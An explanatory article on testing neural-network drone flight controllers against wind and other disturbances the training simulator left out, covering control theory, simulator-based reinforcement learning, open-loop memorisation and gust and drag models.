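# Wind gusts and other unmodelled disturbances as a test of learned flight controllers

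## Learned flight controllers and the disturbances they meet

A flight controller is the program that keeps an aircraft stable and on course. Many times a second, it reads measurements of the aircraft's motion and sends commands to the motors or control surfaces. In a learned flight controller, that program is a neural network. Engineers train the network on recorded data or through simulated trial and error, instead of writing the control rule by hand. Much of the research uses quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. They are cheap to crash, and without a controller they soon tip over.

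Learned controllers have beaten champion human pilots in drone races, but those races took place indoors. Outdoors, a controller must also handle wind, which its training simulator may not have included. If it did not, wind is an unmodelled disturbance, meaning a force, torque or measurement error that occurs in flight but was absent from the simulator.

### Once round the control loop

MonoRace, a racing system from Delft University of Technology, is a good example because Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe every stage of it.

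The loop starts with two sensors on the drone, a camera that takes 90 images a second and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) that measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. A Kalman filter estimates the drone's position, velocity and attitude (which way it is tilted and facing) from their data, because neither sensor measures position directly. The filter uses its last estimate and the IMU readings to predict the drone's current state, then corrects the prediction when the camera detects a race gate whose location is already stored. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the sighting are.

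In MonoRace, the controller is a small network with three layers of 64 neurons. It turns the state estimate and the positions of the next two gates into four motor commands, 500 times a second. The motors take time to respond, and in the Delft model a propeller closes about 63% of the gap to its new speed in 25 milliseconds. The propellers' thrust moves the 966-gram airframe, and the sensors measure the new motion.

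A quadrotor's propellers all push in one direction, up through the body, so the drone has to tilt to accelerate itself sideways. A gust from the side acts immediately and moves the drone before it can correct, because the sensors first have to register the motion, the controller has to change its commands, the propellers have to change speed and the body has to rotate.

Engineers had good controllers for this job long before neural networks. The most common is the PID controller, which computes its command from the error $e$, the gap between where the aircraft should be and where it is:

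$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and an engineer tunes their gains $K$. Without the accumulated sum, a drone in a steady breeze settles some distance downwind, where the correction balances the push. The sum keeps growing while that offset lasts, so it eventually removes the offset, even though the controller has no model of wind.

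A geometric controller handles large tilts better. It works out which way the thrust should point and builds a rotation matrix $R_d$ for the attitude that would achieve this. It then computes the attitude error directly from $R_d$ and the actual rotation matrix $R$:

$$e_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_d^{\top}R - R^{\top}R_d\right)^{\vee}$$

The symbol $\vee$ turns that matrix into a vector of its three independent entries, one for each axis. Rotation matrices avoid the singularities that roll, pitch and yaw angles have at certain attitudes.

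*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compared learned and geometric controllers on a quadrotor with a fixed arm and found that earlier studies had not treated the two equally. With equal treatment, the advantage of learning was much smaller than those studies had claimed. The geometric controller had less steady-state error, the error that remains once the motion has settled, while the learned one did better during fast changes. Wind tests both abilities, since a constant breeze produces a lasting offset and a gust produces a sudden one.

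### How a policy learns in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, score and adjustment. It produces a policy, a function from observations to actions, which here is the learned controller. The trials run in simulation because there are so many of them and nearly all the early ones end in a crash. Swift, the University of Zurich drone that first beat champion pilots, completed the equivalent of 23 days of simulated flight in one hour of computing, according to Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023).

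An episode is one simulated flight, which ends in a crash or at a time limit. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, an earlier Delft paper whose training method MonoRace follows, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) ran 100 simulated drones in parallel. Each episode lasted at most 12 seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds. Training took 100 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of simulated flight.

At each step the simulator hands out a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. In that paper a collision cost 10 points. Otherwise the reward was

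$$r_k = \lVert p_{k-1}-p_g\rVert - \lVert p_k-p_g\rVert - 0.001\,\lVert\Omega\rVert$$

where $p_k$ is the drone's position at step $k$, $p_g$ is the centre of the next gate and $\Omega$ is the rate of rotation. In words, the drone earns a point for each metre it gains on the gate and loses a little for spinning. There is no term for keeping a safety margin. The policy becomes cautious only as far as the simulator punishes recklessness, and a simulator without gusts never punishes a path that a gust would ruin.

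Designers also have to change a reward when a policy exploits it. An early MonoRace policy rapidly switched the motors between minimum and maximum until they overheated, so Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt commands.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm most often used to improve a policy from rewards, and both Delft papers use it. The current policy flies a batch of episodes with some randomness in its actions, so that it tries different things. A second network estimates how much reward usually follows from each situation. PPO then makes actions that did better than this estimate more probable and those that did worse less probable. It limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large change based on one lucky batch can undo what the policy has learned. It then discards the batch and collects a new one. In MonoRace, learning stops before the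 real flight, so the network on the drone is fixed.

What the policy learns depends on the simulator's physics. In a deterministic simulator, the same start and the same actions always give the same flight:

$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $f$ the equations of motion. A stochastic simulator adds a random input $w_k$, which could be a puff of air or an error in a gyroscope reading:

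$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, w_k)$$

The Delft simulators fall somewhere between the two. They use domain randomisation, drawing new vehicle parameters for each episode, but the physics within an episode is deterministic. Flights also vary because the starting positions differ and PPO samples actions randomly, but not because of any disturbance in the air.

A random disturbance is different from an unmodelled one. If the simulator draws a new wind for each flight, training rewards the policy for coping with gusts, even though the policy will never have met the exact gust that hits it outdoors. A policy trained in a simulator without wind gets no such reward. The same wind can therefore be a modelled disturbance for one controller and an unmodelled one for another.

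### Three kinds of disturbance

External forces on the vehicle include wind, disturbed air from other aircraft, and collisions. Minchan Kim, a champion pilot who raced an autonomous drone in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, complained of "really dirty air" from the drones, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Leonard Bauersfeld of the Swift team told Michigan Public that their drone couldn't handle being bumped by a rival and crashed when it happened.

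Measurement errors corrupt the controller's information about the aircraft's motion without directly changing the motion itself. In MonoRace, hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the drone's accelerometers past their limit of 16 g (sixteen times the acceleration of gravity), and the readings became so wrong that the state estimate drifted and the drone crashed. Two of the seven flights with one network ended in crashes, both from this cause. The team replaced the suspect readings with accelerations predicted from a model of the drone. All three flights with this fix succeeded, which is encouraging but a small sample. Electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images on ten recorded flights, and the drone once finished the track with half its images damaged.

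Vehicle-model errors are differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one, such as a weaker motor, a heavier battery or more drag than the equations predict. They can make a controller fail even without wind. Ferede and colleagues measured the parameters of a drone with 3-inch propellers, trained a policy on exactly those values and tested it in 1,000 simulated flights, 0.6% of which ended in a crash. They then flew the real drone three times, using motion capture to track its position. In simulations from the same starting conditions, the policy passed 46 gates each time. On the real drone, it passed 5, 5 and 7, while a policy trained with each parameter varied by up to 10% passed 38 or 39. The simulated tests did not reveal the problem because the test simulator had the same errors as the training simulator.

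A crosswind, a faulty position estimate and a weak motor can each make a drone drift to the left. They can be hard to tell apart from on board, but each needs a different response. One event can also cause several of these problems. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team whose drone raced Kim, told Khaleej Times that another drone flying close by can disturb the sensors of her team's drone, which then loses control.

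### MonoRace and the missing wind

MonoRace is about the best result in learned flight. The paper appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 October 2026 and describes a race held on 11 and 12 April 2025. (TU Delft's news page gives the date as Saturday 14 April, although 14 April 2025 was a Monday, and DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, gives November 2025.) The course was two laps through 11 gates, with openings 1.5 metres wide, in an indoor hall in Abu Dhabi. The drone reached 28 metres per second, had a best time of 16.56 seconds and knocked out three human former world champions.

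The results sheet makes the Delft drone's wins slightly less impressive, because it lists no finishing time for any of the three humans in the heats they lost, or for the drone in the final. Still, the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds, so the drone did have a speed advantage. But at the next championship, in January 2026, Kim beat the autonomous drone of a different team, TII Racing, in the ninth and deciding heat. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), but its drone hit a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

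The Delft network trained in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator", as co-author Guido de Croon called it in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The team randomised the coefficients for thrust, drag and turning moments, the drone's inertia terms, and the motors' speed range and response time. The randomisation range was between ±15% and ±55% of the measured value, depending on the parameter and the network. Live Science also lists sensor noise, but the preprint's table of randomised parameters does not include it, and Bahnam and colleagues write that the control network "expects perfect state estimation".

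Wind played no part in the training. The simulator's equation for drag along the drone's forward axis shows this:

$$D_x = -k_x\,v_x\sum_i\omega_i \;-\; k_{x2}\,v_x\lvert v_x\rvert$$

The $\omega_i$ are the propeller speeds, the $k$'s are drag coefficients and $v_x$ is the drone's own velocity. Real drag depends on velocity relative to the air, so a simulator with wind would subtract the wind speed from $v_x$, but this one assumes the air is still.

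The randomised drag coefficients can stand in for wind to some extent. For the fastest network the team varied $k_x$ by 20%, and at 20 metres per second a 20% increase in that term has the same effect as a headwind of 4 metres per second. But when $v_x$ is zero the drag is zero, whatever the coefficients are, so the simulator applies no drag to a hovering drone. With the paper's nominal values, a real wind of 5 metres per second would push that drone sideways with a force of roughly a tenth of its weight. The simulated drag also always slows the drone, and its coefficients stay fixed for the whole episode, whereas a gust can speed the drone up and comes and goes within seconds.

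There is evidence that the training still gave the drone some tolerance for unmodelled forces. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and moments differed substantially from the model's values, at times by more than 30%, and the drone kept flying. The race was indoors, so it is unknown how much of that tolerance would carry over to wind. In a 2023 commentary on Swift, quoted by Michigan Public, De Croon wrote that to beat human pilots in any environment, a drone would have to deal with "external disturbances such as the wind".

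The Delft team also tested its simulator by flying each network 100 times in simulation, with every parameter randomised by 30%, and comparing the results with the real flights. The simulator predicted completion times well but was much worse at predicting crashes. Bahnam and colleagues attributed this to errors in the camera-based state estimate, which the simulator did not model. It did not model wind either, so it is unclear what success in simulation tells us about flight in moving air.

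## Why a controller can pass in a deterministic simulator and fail in wind

In a deterministic simulator, the same commands always produce the same flight as long as the start never changes. A controller can therefore get a perfect score either by measuring where the drone is and correcting its errors (feedback) or by playing back a fixed list of commands without measuring anything (open-loop control).

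A small push separates them. Suppose a drone should hover at a point, and a wind that was missing from the simulator accelerates it sideways at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds. (That is about half the push that a wind of 5 metres per second would give the hovering Delft racing drone.) The played-back commands do nothing about it, so the drone ends up

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5\times 2^2 = 1\ \text{metre}$$

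off course. It is also moving at 1 metre per second, so without drag it drifts another metre in every second after the wind stops.

Now add feedback that accelerates the drone back by 4 m/s² for every metre of error (a stiffness of 4 s⁻²), with enough damping to stop it oscillating. The error $x$ then follows

$$\ddot{x} = 0.5 - 4\dot{x} - 4x$$

and the drone settles where the push and the correction balance, at $0.5/4 = 0.125$ metres. After two seconds it is already at 0.114 metres. If the wind keeps blowing, an accumulated-sum term like the one in a PID controller brings the offset back to zero.

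The example understates the error from the played-back commands because it assumes that the drone stays level. Almost nothing but its controller keeps a real quadrotor level. If an unmodelled torque gives the drone an angular acceleration of 0.1 radians per second squared, after two seconds it has tilted by 11 degrees and its thrust has carried it 0.65 metres sideways. After three seconds, the tilt is 26 degrees and the sideways error is about 3.3 metres.

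### Memorised commands

Video games provide a clear example of a learner succeeding without feedback. In 2017, the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of deterministic Atari 2600 games, was a standard test for reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this determinism. It stores the action sequences it has tried and the points each earned, then replays the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each sequence only once because the result never changes.

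The team then made the games slightly random by adding "sticky actions". At every step, the game had a 25% chance of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. For comparison, they ran DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
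|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game but a tenth as much in the sticky one. The Brute replays a memorised sequence of actions. If that sequence changes action 20 times and each change has a 75% chance of happening on time, the chance that all 20 do is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. DQN's score barely fell because it chooses its actions based on the current screen.

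The Brute beat DQN in only two of the five games, so memorising a good sequence of actions can be hard even when nothing is random. Still, the deterministic scores for Asterix and Space Invaders were a misleading measure of skill.

Machado and colleagues considered random starting positions, a milder remedy, insufficient because the game is still deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute still do well. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) point out in *STORI* that robustness to sticky actions does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of randomness. Sticky actions corrupt the player's own commands, whereas a gust occurs regardless of what the controller does. When Barsainyan and colleagues added random events outside the player's control to Breakout, such as a ball bouncing off a block without breaking it, scores fell to 15% of their normal level. Some of that fall was unavoidable,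 since unbroken blocks earn no points.

A controller can also do well on robot benchmarks without measuring the body's motion. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved the joints of simulated walkers and swimmers with simple sine-like oscillations, computed in advance. Across five standard tasks, this scored about as well as PPO, with 800 times fewer parameters. The only feedback came from a simple controller at each joint, which held the commanded angle. Sensor noise therefore had no effect on the oscillators, but random 5-newton pushes lowered their scores. On a real four-legged robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 metres per second, while a network that had been faster in simulation reached 0.04. Open-loop control can therefore be a good choice for a machine that is stable enough, but a quadrotor is too unstable for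 it.

Unlike the Brute, a learned flight controller receives the drone's state at every step. But if every training flight follows nearly the same path, the drone's position also indicates how much of the flight has passed. The network can then learn which command to give at each point on the path without learning how to return to the path.

### States missing from training

This happened with simulated walking robots. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies on benchmark tasks whose episodes all began in nearly the same posture. The resulting walker walked well, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The team called such policies "trajectory-centric", meaning they work only near the path they usually follow.

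The team then trained new policies from a much wider range of starting states, including some with the robot lying on the ground, and adjusted the rewards accordingly. They tested the hopper and the walker with a half-second push, which neither had experienced in training, and the policies trained from varied starts travelled furthest. Recovering from a push depends largely on acting well in the state the push leaves the robot in, so it helps to have been in that state during training, even without a push. Likewise, a drone policy that has often started tilted and moving sideways should have practised part of what it needs to do after a gust.

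The amount of variety a controller needs in training depends on the task and the disturbance. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box from between 1 and 100 starting set-ups, then tested it on 100 new ones. The average score (higher is better) was -99 after training on one set-up, -52 after five and -50 after a hundred, so five seemed to be enough.

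With the highest level of noise added to the sensor readings, the policy trained on five set-ups fell to -106, close to the -115 of the policy trained on one. Even the policy trained on a hundred set-ups reached only -94. Varying the starting set-up had prepared the arm for new targets but not for bad measurements. Similarly, a drone trained from varied starts may not be able to handle every kind of disturbance.

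A policy can also learn to ignore information that it would need off its usual path. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. A trained policy takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. From then on, its location reveals the colour, so the network can reach the right goal every time without retaining the signal.

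The researchers then put ice in the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. PPO policies then headed for the wrong goal. Their scores in the icy maze rose early in training, but once they settled on a fixed route, they got worse at recovering from slides and those scores fell, even though their scores in the ordinary maze stayed high.

A drone could learn the same sort of habit. If it always passes a certain point at 15 metres per second, its position predicts its speed, and the network can give the measured speed little weight. In a tailwind, its position would no longer predict its speed. This is speculation, because Suau and colleagues tested only small grid mazes and say they did not study how common the problem is in realistic settings. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones prevented the problem in the icy maze but not in another.

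### The best path is different in moving air

Even a policy that is optimal in a deterministic simulator can fly badly in wind, because randomness changes which path is best.

Suppose a drone has to fly past the edge of a wall. Without disturbances, the fastest path just misses the wall, with no margin. If gusts spread the drone's position around its planned path in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a drone on the fastest path hits the wall half the time. A margin of 0.2 metres, or two standard deviations, cuts that to about 2.3%.

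The best margin depends on what a collision costs. In the Delft reward from the previous section a collision cost 10 points. If each metre of margin costs one point in lost time, the expected cost of a margin $m$ is

$$J(m) = m + 10\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$ is the chance of a collision. For $\sigma = 0.1$ metres, the minimum is at a margin of about 0.27 metres, with a collision rate of 0.3%. For $\sigma = 0.01$ it is at 0.035 metres, and without noise it is at zero. A policy that has found the optimum in a simulator without wind has found a margin of zero, and more training in the same simulator will not widen it.

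Noise can also change which route is best. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, gives the example of a drunken spider that can walk home across a lake by a narrow bridge or take the longer way round. A sober spider should take the bridge, but a drunk one sways at random and would almost certainly fall in, so it should walk round the lake and keep some distance from the shore. In Kappen's calculation the bridge was 0.2 units wide. At the low noise level, random swaying during the crossing had a standard deviation of about 0.06 units, and the shortest path was still the best from most starting points. At the high noise level, the standard deviation was about 0.63 units, roughly three times the width of the bridge.

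Noise also changes when a controller should steer. In another of Kappen's examples, a particle drifts towards a barrier with two small openings, one on each side. Without noise, it should head for one of them straight away, but with noise it should stay near the middle until it gets close, because random motion may carry it towards either opening without any control effort. A drone choosing between two gaps in gusty air faces a similar decision.

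### When the noise-free solution is still right

There is an important case in which noise doesn't change the best controller at all. It needs linear motion, a cost that is quadratic in the error and the command, and noise that simply adds to the motion. In one dimension:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + w_k$$

Here $x$ is the error, $u$ the command and $w$ random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the future cost from the next state is $P x_{k+1}^2$, plus a constant, and a command costs $r u_k^2$. The best command then minimises

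$$r u_k^2 + P\,(a x_k + b u_k)^2 + P\sigma^2$$

The noise appears only in the last term, which is the same for every command. It makes the flight more expensive, but the best command is still

$$u_k = -\frac{abP}{r + b^2 P}\,x_k$$

This formula does not contain $\sigma$. If the controller has only noisy measurements, it can treat its best estimate of $x$ as exact and apply the same gain. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence.

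The result describes the best feedback law, but it doesn't show that a deterministic simulator is good enough for such systems. With a fixed start and no noise, a list of commands computed from that law would get exactly the same score, so training doesn't reward choosing the law over the list. Once there is noise, the difference is large. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the standard linear case, the extra cost of open-loop control, which follows such a list, grows in proportion to the length of the run.

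A drone's motion is nonlinear, but a weaker version of the result covers smooth nonlinear systems with small noise of size $\epsilon$. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Parunandi and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the best noise-free feedback law is used in the noisy system, its cost exceeds the true optimum only by terms of order $\epsilon^4$. Halving the noise cuts that loss to about a sixteenth. According to *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), even an open-loop plan comes within order $\epsilon^2$ of the best expected cost, although its results vary more from run to run. These results are a serious argument for training without wind, at least if the gusts are weak and the drone is far from anything it could hit.

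The argument breaks down when the cost is not smooth. If $V(x)$ is the future cost from the next state $x$, small noise changes its average to roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x+w)] \approx V(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,V''(x)$$

For a quadratic cost, the curvature $V''$ is the same everywhere, so no action can avoid the extra term. When the curvature varies, the controller can lower its expected cost by steering towards states where the curvature is small. A crash is the extreme case, because the cost jumps at the wall and the formula no longer applies. If the noise-free path leaves no margin to the wall, half the flights collide whether the standard deviation of the noise is 10 centimetres or 1 millimetre.

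Motor limits have a similar effect. The linear theory assumes the controller can command any force, but a real drone has limited control authority, which is the force and torque it can produce beyond what steady flight needs. A drone whose propellers can lift twice its weight can tilt by 60 degrees at full thrust without losing height, and it then accelerates sideways at 17 m/s². A time-optimal turn in still air uses all of this thrust. If a gust then pushes the drone outwards, no feedback law can correct the error without losing height, because no thrust is left. In wind, the better policy turns less sharply and keeps some thrust in reserve.

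Hidden state is another exception, because actions can affect what the controller finds out. In the main example of Maynard-Zhang and colleagues, the useful part of the sensor signal is proportional to the command. If the estimated error is close to zero, the certainty-equivalent controller gives almost no command and so learns almost nothing, even if the true error is large. For some parameter values, this controller has only a bounded advantage over open-loop control, however long the run. A controller that sometimes gives a larger command just to get a better reading has an advantage that keeps growing. A camera drone is in a comparable position, since it has to turn towards a gate to correct its position estimate. (Motor speeds and delayed readings are hidden state too.)

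Finally, a controller that is optimal for its model may tolerate very little error in that model. If a linear controller can measure the full state directly, the optimal gain keeps the system stable even when the motors are only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes, or much stronger. There is no similar guarantee when the controller uses an estimate of the state instead. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* gives an example in which the tolerated error in motor strength can be made as small as one likes. A controller and estimator that are together optimal against the modelled noise may therefore go unstable because of a slightly wrong propeller coefficient.

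### Policies that coped without wind in training

In experiments, not every policy trained without disturbances does badly in wind. For *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023), a student project at Lund University, Javeed and López Jiménez trained two policies in simulation to make a small drone rise one metre and hover. They trained one without disturbances and the other with pushes whose direction changed at random, then tested both in simulation against constant pushes.

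The policy trained without disturbances did better than the one trained with them when the push had a sideways component. The two did about equally well against a vertical push, and both got worse as it grew stronger. When the students pushed the real Crazyflie by hand, it returned fairly well to its hovering point. They concluded that the policy was inherently robust and that training with disturbances had not helped.

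The result is real but narrower than it sounds, because the network only chose small movements, up to about 5 centimetres along each axis, and a PID controller ran the motors to carry them out. A PID controller keeps a running sum of past error, which lets it remove the steady error a constant push causes, so much of the robustness may have come from the PID controller rather than the network. When the students let a network command the motors directly, training had still not succeeded after 10 million steps.

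The reward is also a questionable measure of resistance to wind, because a sideways push raised it. The students attribute this to the push tilting the drone, which helped it reach the target sooner.

Still, the policy did learn some feedback, and exploration noise is a likely reason. During training, the students added random noise to each action, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 centimetres after scaling. That is large next to a maximum step of 5 centimetres. The drone kept missing its intended position and the policy had to act from wherever it ended up, so a fixed list of movements would have scored badly. The training algorithm also reused old flights from a stored collection, which kept a wider range of states in the training data. (In the mazes of Suau and colleagues, a large store of old experience protected policies from bad habits.)

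Every training flight began at the same point, so random starts can't explain this result. When the students released the drone from a new point three metres away along each axis, it reached the target by first flying to a place near it and then following the path it had learned in training.

The students thought they had confirmed the findings of *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), which did use random starts. That study trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart without disturbances. PPO's score stayed almost perfect with a constant error of up to 5 newtons in its commands. It was much less robust to forces on the pole itself, which are more like wind. Two algorithms designed for robustness, which train against an opponent that applies disturbances, did no better overall.

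Glossop and colleagues also trained policies with random noise, which gave little or no benefit. Policies trained with little or no noise usually did best, even in noisy tests, and training for up to twice as long didn't change that. They tentatively suggest that the network struggled to learn the cart's behaviour and the noise at the same time. Wang and colleagues also reported that the reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time had great difficulty learning in noisy systems.

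Varying the vehicle during training worked much better, at least on the cart. Policies trained with widely varied pole lengths and masses had an average error of 1.5 when random forces hit the pole, compared with 20.6 for ordinary PPO. In undisturbed tests, their error rose only from 0.18 to 0.28. This fits the tolerance that the Delft racing drone showed after training with varied vehicle parameters and no wind. But Glossop and colleagues found no clear benefit for a simulated quadrotor, where the policy trained with varied parameters never tracked its path as accurately as ordinary PPO. They suspected that the parameter ranges needed better tuning.

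The type of noise probably matters as well. Glossop and colleagues trained with white noise, which takes a new, unrelated value at every step and so mostly cancels itself out. If the push in the example at the start of this section changed at random 50 times a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², it would typically move the drone about 0.12 metres in two seconds, whereas the steady push moved it one metre. In the tests, too, sustained pushes harmed performance far more than white noise did. A policy trained only against rapid, random jolts has had little practice against a wind that keeps blowing from one side.

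## Models of gusts and turbulence, and the forces they produce

Wind pushes a drone mainly through drag, which depends on the drone's velocity relative to the air:

$$\mathbf{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,C_dA\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{rel}\rVert\,\mathbf{v}_{rel}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{rel} = \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the velocity of the wind, $\mathbf{v}$ that of the drone and $\rho$ the density of air, about 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level. The drag area $C_dA$ combines the drone's size and shape. A drone hovering in a wind of 10 metres per second experiences the same drag as one flying at that speed through still air, and a drone drifting with the wind experiences none.

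### Drag and tilt

Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, simulated a 2.59-kilogram quadrotor with a horizontal drag area of 0.038 m². If it hovers in a wind of 12 metres per second, the drag is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.225\times 0.038\times 12^2 \approx 3.4\ \text{N}$$

That force would accelerate the drone at about 1.3 m/s². To stay in place, the drone has to tilt until the horizontal part of its thrust cancels the drag. The tangent of the tilt angle is the acceleration divided by $g$, so the angle is about 7.5 degrees.

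Small drones have a harder time. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, flew a 50-gram quadrotor in fan wind of up to 3.5 metres per second and gave it a drag area of 0.012 m² in simulation. By the same formula the force is only 0.09 newtons, but the acceleration is 1.8 m/s² and the tilt about 10 degrees. The small drone has about 16 times as much drag area per kilogram as the large one, so it must tilt further in less than a third of the wind. (The simulated drag area is probably too large. The drone's motors sit 4.6 centimetres from its centre, and a circle of that radius covers only 0.0066 m².)

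Because drag grows with the square of the relative speed, a gust adds more drag when the wind is already strong. In a steady wind of 8 metres per second, a gust that adds 2 metres per second raises the drag by 56%.

Some simulators use a different law. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) uses one in which drag is proportional to the relative speed and to the sum of the propeller speeds, and the same gust raises the drag by only 25%. If the two laws give the same drag at 8 metres per second, the square law gives one and a half times as much as the other at 12. Readers therefore need to know the drag law as well as the wind speed to judge how hard a test is.

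### Control authority

How much wind a drone can resist depends on its thrust-to-weight ratio $T$. At full thrust the propellers produce a force of $Tmg$. The vertical part of it has to equal the weight $mg$ if the drone is to keep its height. By Pythagoras, the sideways part is then $mg\sqrt{T^2-1}$, and the largest sideways acceleration is

$$a_{max} = g\sqrt{T^2-1}$$

This is the drone's sideways control authority. The table compares it with the push of an 8 m/s wind on three simulated quadrotors. The push figures for the first and last drones are Huang's rough estimates, and the figure for the middle one comes from the square law.

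| Quadrotor | Thrust-to-weight ratio | Authority (m/s²) | Push at 8 m/s (m/s²) | Share of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 g Crazyflie | 2.25 | 19.8 | about 8 | 40% |
| 2.59 kg quadrotor | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 0.83 kg racer | 4.17 | 39.7 | about 0.5 | 1% |

Countering the same wind takes two fifths of the Crazyflie's control authority but almost none of the racer's, so flying the racer in that wind may be a very easy test of a policy.

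Software can reduce the authority further. The classical controller that Al Tasim and Sun used never commands a tilt of more than 35 degrees, which at constant height limits the sideways acceleration to $g\tan 35°$, or 6.9 m/s², less than a third of what the motors could deliver. Vertical authority is also smaller than the table suggests, since a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.5 can accelerate upwards at only 1.5 $g$.

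### Vertical gusts and wings

An aeroplane is much more sensitive to vertical gusts. Its lift depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If an aeroplane flies at speed $V$ into an updraught of speed $w$, the air arrives from slightly below, and the angle of attack grows by about

$$\Delta\alpha \approx \frac{w}{V}$$

An updraught of 2 metres per second adds 0.13 radians, or 7.6 degrees, to the angle of attack of a small aeroplane flying at 15 metres per second. A typical wing's lift coefficient increases by about 5 per radian, so here it rises by about 0.67. If the coefficient was 0.6 in level flight, the lift more than doubles, unless the wing stalls first. A headwind gust of the same speed raises the lift by only 28%.

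### Steady wind and shear

The simplest wind model is a constant velocity. Friction slows the air near the ground, so a better model lets the speed grow with height $z$. This change is called shear, and a common formula for it is the power law

$$U(z) = U_{ref}\left(\frac{z}{z_{ref}}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{7}$$

For a wind of 8 metres per second at a height of 10 metres, the power law gives 5.8 metres per second at 1 metre and 11.1 at 100 metres. Al Tasim and Sun use the power law above 10 metres and also turn the wind direction by 3 to 8 degrees per 100 metres of height.

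Wind shear affects a drone only when it changes height, as in climbing or landing, because the wind it meets then changes with time. Moorhouse and Heffley, in *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence*, describe a severe version in MIL-F-8785C, the US military specification for how piloted aeroplanes should handle, in which the wind turns by 90 degrees over a set change in height. The idea came from the wind during a real accident. The aircraft was capable of handling that wind, but it gave no obvious warning and made a busy landing harder.

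### The 1-cosine gust

A single gust is usually modelled as one smooth hump, the 1-cosine gust:

$$w(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{peak}\,\big(1-\cos(2\pi s/\ell)\big) \quad \text{for } s \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } \ell$$

The wind rises from zero to $w_{peak}$ and falls back to zero over the length $\ell$, and $s$ is the distance into the gust. For a hovering drone the gust drifts past at the speed of the mean wind $U$, so $s = Ut$. (Moorhouse and Heffley note that MIL-F-8785C specifies only the rising half. An engineer can use one half as a lasting change of wind or join two to make the full hump.)

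A gust's length matters as much as its peak. The next table uses the feedback controller from the previous section, which accelerates the drone back toward its target at 4 m/s² per metre of error and has no integral term. Each gust accelerates the drone by at most 1 m/s² and passes at 8 m/s.

| Gust length | Duration | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 0.16 s | 1.5 cm |
| 5 m | 0.63 s | 5.6 cm |
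| 20 m | 2.5 s | 16.5 cm |
| 50 m | 6.25 s | 22 cm |

A push that lasted forever would cause a displacement of 25 centimetres. If the controller had an integral term, it would cancel much of a slow gust, so gusts of intermediate length would cause the largest displacement.

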